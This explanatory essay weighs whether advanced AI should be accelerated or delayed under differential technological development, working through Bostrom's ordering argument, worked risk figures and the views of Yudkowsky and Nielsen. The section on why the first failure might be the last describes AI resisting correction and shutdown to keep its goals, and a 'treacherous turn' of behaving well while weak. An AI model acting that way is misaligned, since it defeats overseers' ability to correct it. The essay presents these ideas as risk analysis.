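# Should Advanced AI Be Sped Up or Slowed Down? Its Place in Differential Technological Development

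## What does it mean to speed up or slow down a technology to reduce risk?

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing risk by delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways in which humanity might destroy itself or ruin its prospects. In energy policy, for example, governments support solar power partly so that people burn less coal. It is much harder to decide whether to speed up or slow down advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, because it might help to prevent pandemics and wars but might also be more dangerous than either. *Existential Risks* put superintelligence, a still more capable form of AI, among the technologies to speed up, but many later writers would delay it.

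### Timing instead of bans

Bostrom starts from the premise that bans on technologies are hard to enforce. If a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it, because the world contains many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. Technologies that need rare materials or large factories are easier to police. For some others, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, imperfect enforcement is good enough. But a ban on microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild would fail even if it stopped 99 builders out of 100, because a single breach would be fatal.

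This rests on a broader premise that Bostrom later named the technology completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Anders Sandberg defends a loose version of it in his book chapter *Differential Technology Development*. The strict version is false because there are far more possible machines than anyone will ever build. The relevant question is whether somebody who wants a significant capability can get it. Sandberg reviewed past bans and found some that were mostly effective but none that was completely effective.

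Policy can still affect how fast technologies develop and the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. Both may well exist eventually, but if the weapons come first, an attacker can for a time release a pathogen that nobody can detect or treat. Policy can change how long that period lasts. Bostrom treats developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an edge over its adversaries.

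Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) quotes his wording in full. This version singles out technologies that raise existential risk, and it includes protection against natural hazards as well as against other inventions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but Bostrom does not class it as an existential disaster, because humanity could recover.

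Sandberg offers two imagined histories to show how the order in which technologies arrive could matter, even if they all arrive eventually. In the first, vaccines come before long sea voyages, so the voyages need not have brought massive epidemics to the New World. Nothing about vaccines ruled out this order, and records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549, so the gap was not enormous. In the second, space rockets come before the discovery of radioactivity, so some people may already live on other planets by the time anyone builds a nuclear weapon. Nobody can test such stories, and the second is a stretch. The first is more persuasive because the protective technology was simple and acted directly on the harm.

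### Safety, defence and substitutes

Bostrom's definition leaves open what a protective technology looks like. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, set out to turn the idea into a working principle for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). Most efforts at responsible innovation try to shape one technology at a time, whereas this paper looks across a whole portfolio for technologies that reduce the risks of others. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the strategy but keeps its substance. *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, their summary for an online forum, gives four categories, which the table below pairs with examples, most of them from Sandberg's chapter.

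| Category | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Fossil-fuel power; pathogens modified to spread more easily |
| Safety technology | Lowers the risk by modifying the risky technology | Carbon capture at power plants; code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | Vaccines; seat belts and airbags |
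| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power; replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals |

These categories overlap. Sandberg classes seat belts as a defence, though one could as easily call them a modification of the car. For policy, the label matters less than how the two technologies are linked. A funder who wants to reduce a given risk can look for a technology that fixes the source, blocks the harm, or makes the source unnecessary.

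Low-emission energy is the model case for Sandbrink and colleagues. Solar power began as a substitute too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. People often developed it at first because they worried those fuels would run out, and pollution and climate change became strong motives later. Persistent effort succeeded because of Swanson's law, which says that each doubling of the total volume of solar modules shipped has cut their price by about 20%. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. Cheaper modules increase sales, which bring the next doubling sooner. By 2025 the world was adding more than 700 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year, according to Skeptical Science's *Transition risk*.

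The energy case makes the strategy look somewhat better than it is, because researchers understood the harm from fossil fuels well before solar power was cheap, the harm builds up over decades, and solar panels pose little danger themselves.

### When the strategy is workable

Sandbrink and colleagues say that anyone applying the strategy must be able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and to change when it arrives relative to others. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and that the strategy can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. They present it as one way to generate policy options, which then need a fuller assessment.

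People have sometimes failed to foresee what a technology would do. When asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, its inventor, Hiram Maxim, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists, for example, could tell from the energy in nuclear reactions that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves steadily, because people can extrapolate from weaker versions, and when it spreads slowly, because they can watch the effects and respond.

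Speeding up a protective technology has an advantage over delaying a risky one because it needs only one willing funder. Delay requires restraint from everyone able to carry out the risky project, and the more such actors there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the risk and go ahead. Funding works best where researchers have neglected a topic or already have a technical core to improve. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets most of these conditions. Cryptographers could see years ahead that a large quantum computer would break most current encryption, and the new encryption addresses that problem directly.

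The strategy is harder to apply to AI. Sandberg expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and mix good with bad, and AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to do AI research, gives the example of a system that finds software flaws, which helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. It also raises the possibility that automating AI research will bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them, partly because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to speed up. Some critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones at all. Another of Sandberg's conditions is that people can make the protective technology itself safe, which matters far more for AI than for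 solar panels.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether delay is wise also depends on whether the danger builds up over time. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year for it to happen. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way. A disaster's hazard rate is the chance per year that it happens, provided it has not happened yet.

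Transition risk is the one-off risk of passing into a new condition. Bostrom calls it step risk, and the term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the two kinds of risk to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate chance of death, but if it succeeds, it removes most of the daily danger.

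Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of disaster each year. The chance of getting through fifty years is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so the accumulated risk is about 4.9%. Over a hundred years it is about 9.5%. Suppose instead that the world must at some point take a single gamble with a 5% chance of disaster. The risk is 5% whether people take the gamble this year or in fifty years, unless they use the time to make it safer.

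Over fifty years the two dangers are almost the same size, but they call for different responses. State risk always gives some reason to hurry, because each year out of the vulnerable condition avoids a year of risk. For transition risk, *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, finds no general presumption for or against postponement, because the right choice depends on whether preparation helps.

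The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk. The transition is usually the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. McAleese uses an early definition from Bostrom that explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only beats everyone at chess or at proving theorems does not qualify. Advanced AI is a less demanding standard, close to what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that definitions of AGI vary. Many refer to human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

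The calculation simplifies the real choice. Superintelligence may have no single launch date, as Bostrom concedes, and may arrive through many small advances and deployments. The hazard rate of the world without it is also unlikely to stay constant. Synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology could each bring a dangerous transition, so a long wait for AI might mean going through them without its help.

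### Classifying a technology

In differential technological development, classifying a technology means judging whether its earlier arrival would lower or raise total existential risk, which McAleese defines as the probability, accumulated over time, of an existential catastrophe from any cause. This requires comparing a history in which the technology arrives sooner with one in which it arrives later, including everything else that the change in timing would affect.

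A technology can therefore be very beneficial and still belong on the list to delay. Suppose that a new technology would cure most diseases but also carries the 5% chance of extinction from the calculation above, and that ten years of research would cut that chance to 1%. Most of the benefit would still be available after ten years, whereas extinction cannot be undone. Sandberg's sea voyages are a similar case, since ocean-going ships would have been just as useful after vaccines. During the delay, people who might have lived will die. Someone deciding what to do may give those deaths great weight, but the classification leaves them out because it concerns only the effect on total risk.

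Conversely, a technology with serious dangers of its own belongs on the list to speed up if its early arrival removes more risk than it adds. Bostrom reasoned this way about superintelligence in 2002.

McAleese distinguishes two ways to make AI arrive before other dangerous technologies. Developers can speed up AI, which leaves less time to make it safe, or governments can slow down the other technologies, which leaves that time unchanged. The length of any delay to AI also matters. If safety research has diminishing returns, a short delay might lower total risk while a very long one raises it, because each additional year improves safety less than the year before but adds just as much risk from other sources.

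Whether speeding up or slowing down AI reduces risk therefore depends on how large the other hazards are, how much AI would reduce them, and how much more time would reduce the danger from AI itself. Suppose the 5% gamble in the earlier example is the arrival of superintelligence, and assume first that success completely ends the hazard of 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years then adds about 1% of risk from that hazard, so waiting lowers total risk only if preparation reduces the risk from superintelligence to below about 4%.

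With a hazard of 1% a year, however, ten years of waiting would carry a cumulative risk of about 9.6%, which even a perfectly safe transition at the end could not make up for. Estimates of the real hazards vary widely. Ord's figures, as McAleese reports them, put existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for this century. Someone who worries mainly about asteroids can therefore be patient about AI, but there is more reason to hurry if engineered pandemics are likely soon and AI would stop them.

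It is uncertain whether an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what its developers or users intend, would remove all later existential risks. McAleese treats it as nearly a matter of definition that it could. Sandberg is less sure, because some risks may be beyond even a superintelligence and its existence may create new ones. If success removed only half of the yearly hazard, the ten-year wait in the example would give up half as much protection, and preparation would need to reduce the risk from building superintelligence only to about 4.5%.

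Delay reduces the danger from AI itself only if safety research, laws and institutions improve in the meantime, and they may improve at different speeds depending on when the delay happens. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a technology of unknown danger, includes a variant in which a harmful technology can become harmless at some rate, and that rate falls or stays the same as the technology becomes more widely used. On that assumption, a year of delay before AI spreads through the economy can reduce risk more than a year of delay afterwards. If nothing useful happens during the ten years, the world in the example still faces its 5% risk at the end, and its total risk has risen from 5% to about 5.9%.

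## Why was superintelligence first listed as a technology to speed up?

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early largely because of the danger from molecular nanotechnology. In 2002 he ranked its deliberate misuse first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Molecular nanotechnology means building machines with atomic precision, and a mature form of it would let people make bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. If a terrorist or a suicidal government released such robots, they could consume the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. Bostrom expected them to be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them, which would leave the world unprotected for some time.

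Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth in the same ranking, after nuclear war and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. The advice to hurry therefore came from an argument about which danger humanity should face first, not from a belief that AI was harmless.

### The argument from order

The argument takes up one paragraph of *Existential Risks*, and Bostrom made it again in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It has three premises:

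1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well would reduce other risks, above all the risk from nanotechnology. It could advise people on policy, and it would speed up research so much that defences would follow the first dangerous robots sooner.
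3. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Humanity would have to survive one danger and then the other.

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Its designers need to take care in choosing its goals, because the first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with it. The whole future could then depend on those goals. In Bostrom's example of a mistake, a system whose top goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Careful work takes time, so the two aims conflict, and Bostrom did not say how much delay the care would justify.

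Yudkowsky (2001) had reasoned in much the same way in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building AI with benevolent goals. Yudkowsky thought AI was safer than nanotechnology but called this logically irrelevant. He relied instead on the claim that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI.

The third premise may also be too mild. Bostrom listed very powerful computers among the likely products of molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make it easier to give an AI good goals, and that with enough computing power even people who know little about AI could build one. If he is right, nanotechnology would make the later development of superintelligence riskier.

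Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a human brain and copy it into software, a process called uploading. Someone who thinks it important for superintelligence to start from an uploaded person might therefore want nanotechnology first. Uploading is attractive because a successful upload would keep the original person's values. But *Existential Risks* also describes an upload that improves its own mind until it far outstrips everyone else, prevents other people from uploading, and shapes the future to suit itself. Starting from a human mind is safer only if the right person is uploaded, or if no single upload gets so far ahead.

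### Working the argument with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and another new technology carries 5%. If AI comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 10%. If the other technology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The total risk is then 14.5%.

AI should come first in this example even though it is the more dangerous technology. People face AI's 10% risk in either order, so the order only determines whether they also face the other technology's 5% risk. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Bostrom's ranking of nanotechnology as more dangerous than superintelligence. It does assume that AI would be good at removing the other risk and that AI's own risk would stay about the same however long people wait. The table shows what happens when either assumption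 changes.

| Order and effect | Chance of survival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, other risk removed | 0.90 | 10% |
| AI first, other risk halved | 0.90 × 0.975 | 12.3% |
| AI first, other risk unchanged | 0.90 × 0.95 | 14.5% |
| AI first, other risk tripled | 0.90 × 0.85 | 23.5% |
| Other technology first, AI risk unchanged | 0.95 × 0.90 | 14.5% |
| Other technology first, AI risk cut to 5.3% | 0.95 × 0.947 | 10% |

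Delaying superintelligence is better if people use the extra time to cut AI's own risk below about 5.3%, which means nearly halving it. The same threshold applies to Bostrom's exception for uploading, under which nanotechnology should come first if superintelligence through uploading would carry a risk below that level.

That threshold assumes that the other technology will certainly arrive during the delay. If the chance of its arrival were only one in five, waiting would be worthwhile once AI's risk fell below about 9.1%. Models that use yearly rates of risk make the comparison more precise.

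AI can also fail to reduce the other risk. If it leaves that risk unchanged, the total risk is 14.5% in either order. If it triples that risk, the total is 23.5%, and hurrying AI has made the world much more dangerous even if the AI itself causes no catastrophe.

The first premise matters as much as the other two. A world that never built superintelligence would face only the 5% risk, half the best total in the table. Bostrom thought this option unrealistic. Whether he was right depends on how far people can hold back a profitable technology. Yudkowsky warned that wishful thinking could draw people to it. For example, a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all existential risk, and a 90% risk otherwise, carries a total risk of 85.5%. That is far worse than accepting a 20% risk, but someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the plan.

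### Would AI help the defender?

Bostrom's second premise depends on AI shortening the time between a new weapon and the defence against it. Nielsen (2024) calls this "not obvious at all" in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, because superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped offence more than defence.

In a second made-up example, human researchers would need 10 years to develop self-copying robots and 14 years to develop a defence, which would leave the world exposed for 4 years. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the robots arrive after 5 years and the defence after 7, so the exposure falls to 2 years. This is the effect Bostrom had in mind. But if AI doubles only the speed of the weapons research, the robots arrive after 5 years and the defence still takes 14, so the world is exposed for 9 years, more than twice as long as without AI.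 Even if AI speeds up both, the danger begins 5 years sooner, which gives governments less time to prepare.

Yudkowsky's answer was that a benevolent AI working on nanotechnology could choose to develop defences and refuse to design weapons. If many researchers were such AIs, protective technologies would tend to come first. This would work if every capable AI behaved that way, but Nielsen points out that making one system respect human values doesn't ensure that an enemy's system will. Within a few years, small teams with modest resources can also often build systems that outperform today's leading ones, so careful developers may not keep their lead. Yudkowsky's answer therefore needs a further condition, such as a first superintelligence powerful enough to keep the others in check.

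Nielsen also suggests that Bostrom's 2002 verdict now looks strange because public concern has changed. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence. By 2024 the reverse was true, and Nielsen suspected that few people would still count work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. People may judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind, in which case the shift in public discussion changed their opinion.

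The early forecasts support Nielsen's suspicion. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which did not happen, and AI only around 2020. The post also mocks the use of speculative probabilities to justify any amount of spending. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, then even a 10^-40 chance of saving them amounts to an expected trillion lives, and on that basis the satirist asks for a million dollars a year to build friendly AI. This is a fair criticism of arguments that multiply a tiny chance by an enormous stake. Bostrom's argument instead compares the risk from AI with another risk, both supposed to be substantial, but it does need that other risk to be real and fairly close.

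Nielsen's explanation also cannot show that the old verdict was wrong. People may have worried too little about AI in 2002 and may worry too little about other technologies now. People still make the argument even though the fear of nanotechnology has faded. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records five speakers who argued that advanced AI could solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. The strength of the argument now depends on what AI could do about each of these threats.

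### Engineered pandemics

AI could help against an engineered pandemic by detecting an outbreak early and speeding up the design of vaccines and drugs. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists monitoring for biological threats among the applications that target a particular risk. It also covers applications that improve people's forecasts or help them coordinate. Tools like these could be useful well before superintelligence exists.

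The weakness is that biology seems to favour the attacker. Bostrom described an Australian experiment in which researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The team soon published its work, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep such results secret. After designing a vaccine, defenders must also test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people while the disease spreads, and faster thinking helps with only part of that work.

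AI may also increase the number of attackers. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), AI assistants could give the necessary skills to orders of magnitude more people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how improvements in language models would change the danger. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if the models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

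This fivefold increase is larger than the tripling in the table, but the two are only loosely comparable. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and these estimates are opinions about hypothetical abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work.

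The forecast still shows a problem with the ordering argument, which leaves out the weaker systems that people will build and release before superintelligence. Some of these may be able to help an attacker make a virus before any AI can stop one. Speeding up AI might bring protection sooner, but it would also bring this period of risk sooner.

### Nuclear war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several ways advanced AI could make war less likely. It could help monitor arms-control agreements, so each side would need to trust the other less. It might be less prone than human leaders to misread an opponent's intentions. It might also let countries make binding commitments, and economic growth from AI could remove some of the scarcity that people fight over.

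These benefits come with corresponding risks. Automated warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country that feared losing its weapons might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also harder for governments to count or measure than missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war.

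AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that suffers a first strike can retaliate with its surviving weapons. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. Bostrom expected in 2003 that a superintelligence would probably develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. If one country had such weapons and every other country accepted this, the danger of nuclear war could end. But a rival that saw the weapons coming would have a reason to attack first. Nielsen recalls the same dispute over Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It looked purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely.

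The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If so, AI would not disarm any country or end the nuclear threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear were unjustified. They see reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

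Much of this extra danger would come while countries were still racing towards superintelligence, before it could keep the peace. Preventing nuclear war would also reduce existential risk only modestly if Ord's low estimate of the existential risk from such a war is right. A country might have good reasons to want AI that prevents a nuclear war, since one could kill a vast number of people without ending humanity, but this does little to justify taking a larger risk of extinction.

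### Asteroids

Asteroids are the hazard AI would most clearly help against, but they also give the least reason to hurry. An aligned superintelligence could find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. It could also help people settle other planets, so that civilisation would survive the loss of the Earth. McAleese also gives settling other planets as the answer to supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Nobody gains from an asteroid strike, so protecting against one does not set off an arms race the way a missile shield might.

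People can deal with most of the risk from asteroids without superintelligence. Bostrom used an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. An object would probably have to be even larger to cause human extinction. Bostrom thought that, with enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting such an object, and he recommended more money for the programmes that map them. Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids at about 1 in a million per century, according to McAleese.

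### Technologies still to come

The case for speeding up AI is strongest when the dangers it could remove are new and growing. McAleese combines three of Ord's risk estimates: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for a further group of human-made dangers. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If AI arrived before these dangers and removed them all, it would prevent nearly as much risk as it created.

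More than half of that 8%, however, comes from sources other than engineered pandemics, most of them dangers that nobody has yet described. No one can say how AI would stop an unknown technology from causing a disaster. The general hope is that a mind much better than ours at science and planning would also be better at noticing and solving new problems. That is reasonable, but the same mind would also be better at creating them. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost every technology that people can now foresee, and many others, so it could bring forward the technologies it was supposed to guard against.

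A more specific proposal is that AI would watch over everyone. Only a few governments have been able to build nuclear weapons, but McAleese notes that advances in synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Persuading most people to behave would then not be enough, and safety might require universal surveillance or much better cooperation between countries. Yudkowsky imagined a benevolent AI that would act as an operating system for the solar system, leaving people free to do as they liked unless they tried to harm somebody. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed an "AGI Nanny" to guide humanity through the arrival of dangerous technologies.

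Such a guardian could block even an unforeseen threat if it recognised the attack in time. But it would need more power than any government has ever had, and a mistake in its goals, or in those of the people who controlled it, could be permanent. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to promote, but he warned that dictators could use it and said that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless somebody designs a provably beneficial form. Yet Nielsen has gradually come to think it at least plausible that superintelligence will be "absolutely essential" for developing protective technologies, and calls this prospect unsettling.

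## Why do others see advanced AI as the main hazard?

People who would delay advanced AI usually think it differs in kind from other dangerous technologies. A capable enough AI could pursue goals that nobody meant to give it and act to stop people from correcting it, whereas a virus cannot make plans and somebody has to launch a nuclear missile. AI could also speed up other research, including work on pathogens and weapons.

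Yudkowsky (2006) set out much of this case in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared as a book chapter in 2008. He argued that progress in AI should not be grouped with progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because better AI, unlike a taller skyscraper, might help to build its own successor.

### Why the first failure might be the last

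The argument begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Brundage (2015) imagines an agent as clever as Einstein who wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The thesis shows that a brilliant AI with terrible goals is possible, but how likely one is depends on how hard it is to give a machine the goals people want. In an example Brundage takes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might bury them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

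Bostrom also argues that very different goals lead to some of the same sub-goals. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more by staying switched on, keeping its goals as they are and acquiring resources. The grass-counter would count less grass if its developers gave it another job, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death or hate people.

None of this would matter much if people could always win the resulting conflict. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of professors. On a scale that starts with amoebas, the range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. He also imagines a very fast AI that works out how proteins fold, has a laboratory make some, and acquires molecular nanotechnology in about a week. He admitted that this was only a story. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely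 solved the problem of predicting protein structures, and nothing like the rest of the story has followed. But AlphaFold doesn't make plans, so it tests only a small part of the story.

If these claims are right, the usual way of making technology safe, which is to learn from accidents, may not work for advanced AI. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators look for the cause and engineers improve the next design. If an AI has the wrong goals and enough power to stop anyone from changing them, engineers may never get the chance to build a better one. Tests may not reveal the problem beforehand either. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because that serves its goals, and stops once it is too strong for people to correct.

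How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that an AI able to do its own research would improve very quickly and leave every other project behind. Brundage collects several doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson sees intelligence as a collection of many separate skills, with no single change that would improve them all. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when they get more money. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that progress might stall as complexity grows, though he has since become one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. If Hanson is right, people would probably meet many dangerous systems of moderate strength before any that could defeat everyone, and could learn from them.

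### Less time to adapt

Even an AI that obeys its owners could be hazardous because of what it helps them invent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin and the structure of DNA, but also the atomic bomb and new biological and chemical weapons. After the first nuclear explosion, governments took 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. At ten times the speed, they would have had a little over two years. AI might help diplomats draft treaties faster, but holding elections and building trust between rivals would be harder to speed up.

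Despite these dangers, Yudkowsky still wanted a benevolent AI to come before nanotechnology, for the same reason as in 2001. The case for delay therefore also requires that waiting reduce the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from everything else.

### What changed in 2014

Bostrom moved towards that premise in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter for an online reading group, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. The 2002 ordering argument still has force if nanotechnology is about to arrive, but much less if the other dangers are small or distant and people can use the extra years to prepare.

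*State vs. step risk* argues more generally that most of the danger seems to come from entering new conditions, not from staying in the present one. Natural hazards are usually state risks, while human-made hazards, which account for most existential risk, are more often transition risks. Nuclear war is an important exception.

Ord's later figures show how low state risks favour patience. His estimates for new human-made dangers come to about 8% over a century, or roughly 0.8% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and a successful superintelligence would remove all other dangers. A ten-year delay would then lower total risk if it cut the risk from AI to below about 9.2%, which is a modest target for ten years of work. But if engineered pandemics are likely within the next few years, the risk is not spread evenly and the delay would add more than 0.8%.

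Bostrom's attitude to computers changed too. In a passage of the 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom recommended pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible". By 2014 he thought that faster progress in hardware was probably bad on an impersonal view, which also counts the people who would exist only if humanity survives. He thought it would bring superintelligence sooner, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they had built, and help small projects compete, which he expected to care less about safety.

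Plentiful hardware could also create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in AI capability once somebody finds the right methods. People would have little time to respond. Bostrom saw one advantage in such a jump, because a project that got far ahead could end up with no rivals, which would avoid a contest among several superintelligences.

Hardware had brought benefits such as the internet, but Bostrom thought existing computers were already good enough for many uses that help people communicate and deliberate. *Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that people could have made the same mistake in most periods, such as the 1960s, when computing power probably also seemed sufficient.

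The book is also less favourable to uploading, which was the main exception in 2002. Research on copying the brain might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without a person's values. Even if uploading worked, people might later face a second transition, to AI. Bostrom thought copying brains would probably make the first transition safer, but he could not say whether it would lower the combined risk of both.

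*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's arguments, includes one for making people smarter, since they might then be better at working out how to control AI. It also includes one for starting AI research early. Under this argument, society will prepare seriously only when a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts early will give it more time to prepare because less advanced supporting technology will make the work take longer. Whatever the argument's merits in 2014, it gives no reason to go faster now that companies have started, because hurrying would shorten the time to prepare.

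### Does the empty sky make waiting riskier?

The 2014 verdict holds only if the state risks of waiting are low, and Amodei argued that the absence of visible aliens casts doubt on this. About 10^22 stars are within sight, but nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation around any of them. Between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. Humanity is already past it if the hard step is the origin of life, but if it still lies ahead, it stops almost every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

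AI is a poor candidate for the Great Filter, whatever keeps the universe from filling with visible civilizations, because a superintelligence that killed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. Amodei concluded that people should worry less about AI and more about whatever might come before it, including dangers nobody has thought of. On at least one account of how to reason from one's own existence, the filter probably lies ahead of us, because more observers reach our stage if the earlier steps are easy.

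Members of the reading group raised two good objections. An AI could destroy a civilisation without ever leaving that civilisation's planet. And the other known risks don't look deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the filter is behind us. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued that scientists know so little about the origin of life that there is a substantial chance humanity is alone in the observable universe. If it is, no later disaster is needed to explain the silence.

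Even a filter that lies ahead would only weakly support hurrying to build AI, because if it stops almost every civilisation, it has presumably stopped those that hurried too.

### Will progress in AI solve the problem?

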